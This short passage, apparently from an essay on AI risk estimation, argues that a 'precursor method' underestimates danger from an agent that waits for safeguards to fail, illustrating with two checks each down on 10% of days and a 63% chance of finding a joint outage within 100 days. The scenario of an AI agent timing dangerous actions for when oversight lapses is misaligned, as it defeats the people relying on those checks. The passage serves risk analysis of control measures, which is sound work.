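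The precursor method has a similar weakness. It works well for failures that occur independently of the safeguards, as the erratic failures of AI agents seem to, but it can underestimate the risk from an agent that waits for the safeguards to fail. Suppose that two independent checks on an AI agent are each down on a random 10% of days, so both are down on 1% of days. An agent that makes one dangerous mistake on a random day has a 1% chance of getting past both. An agent that can tell when both checks are down, and waits for such a day, has a 63% chance of finding one within 100 days. Using the first figure for the second agent would underestimate the risk by a factor of 63, even with perfect records of how often the checks fail.
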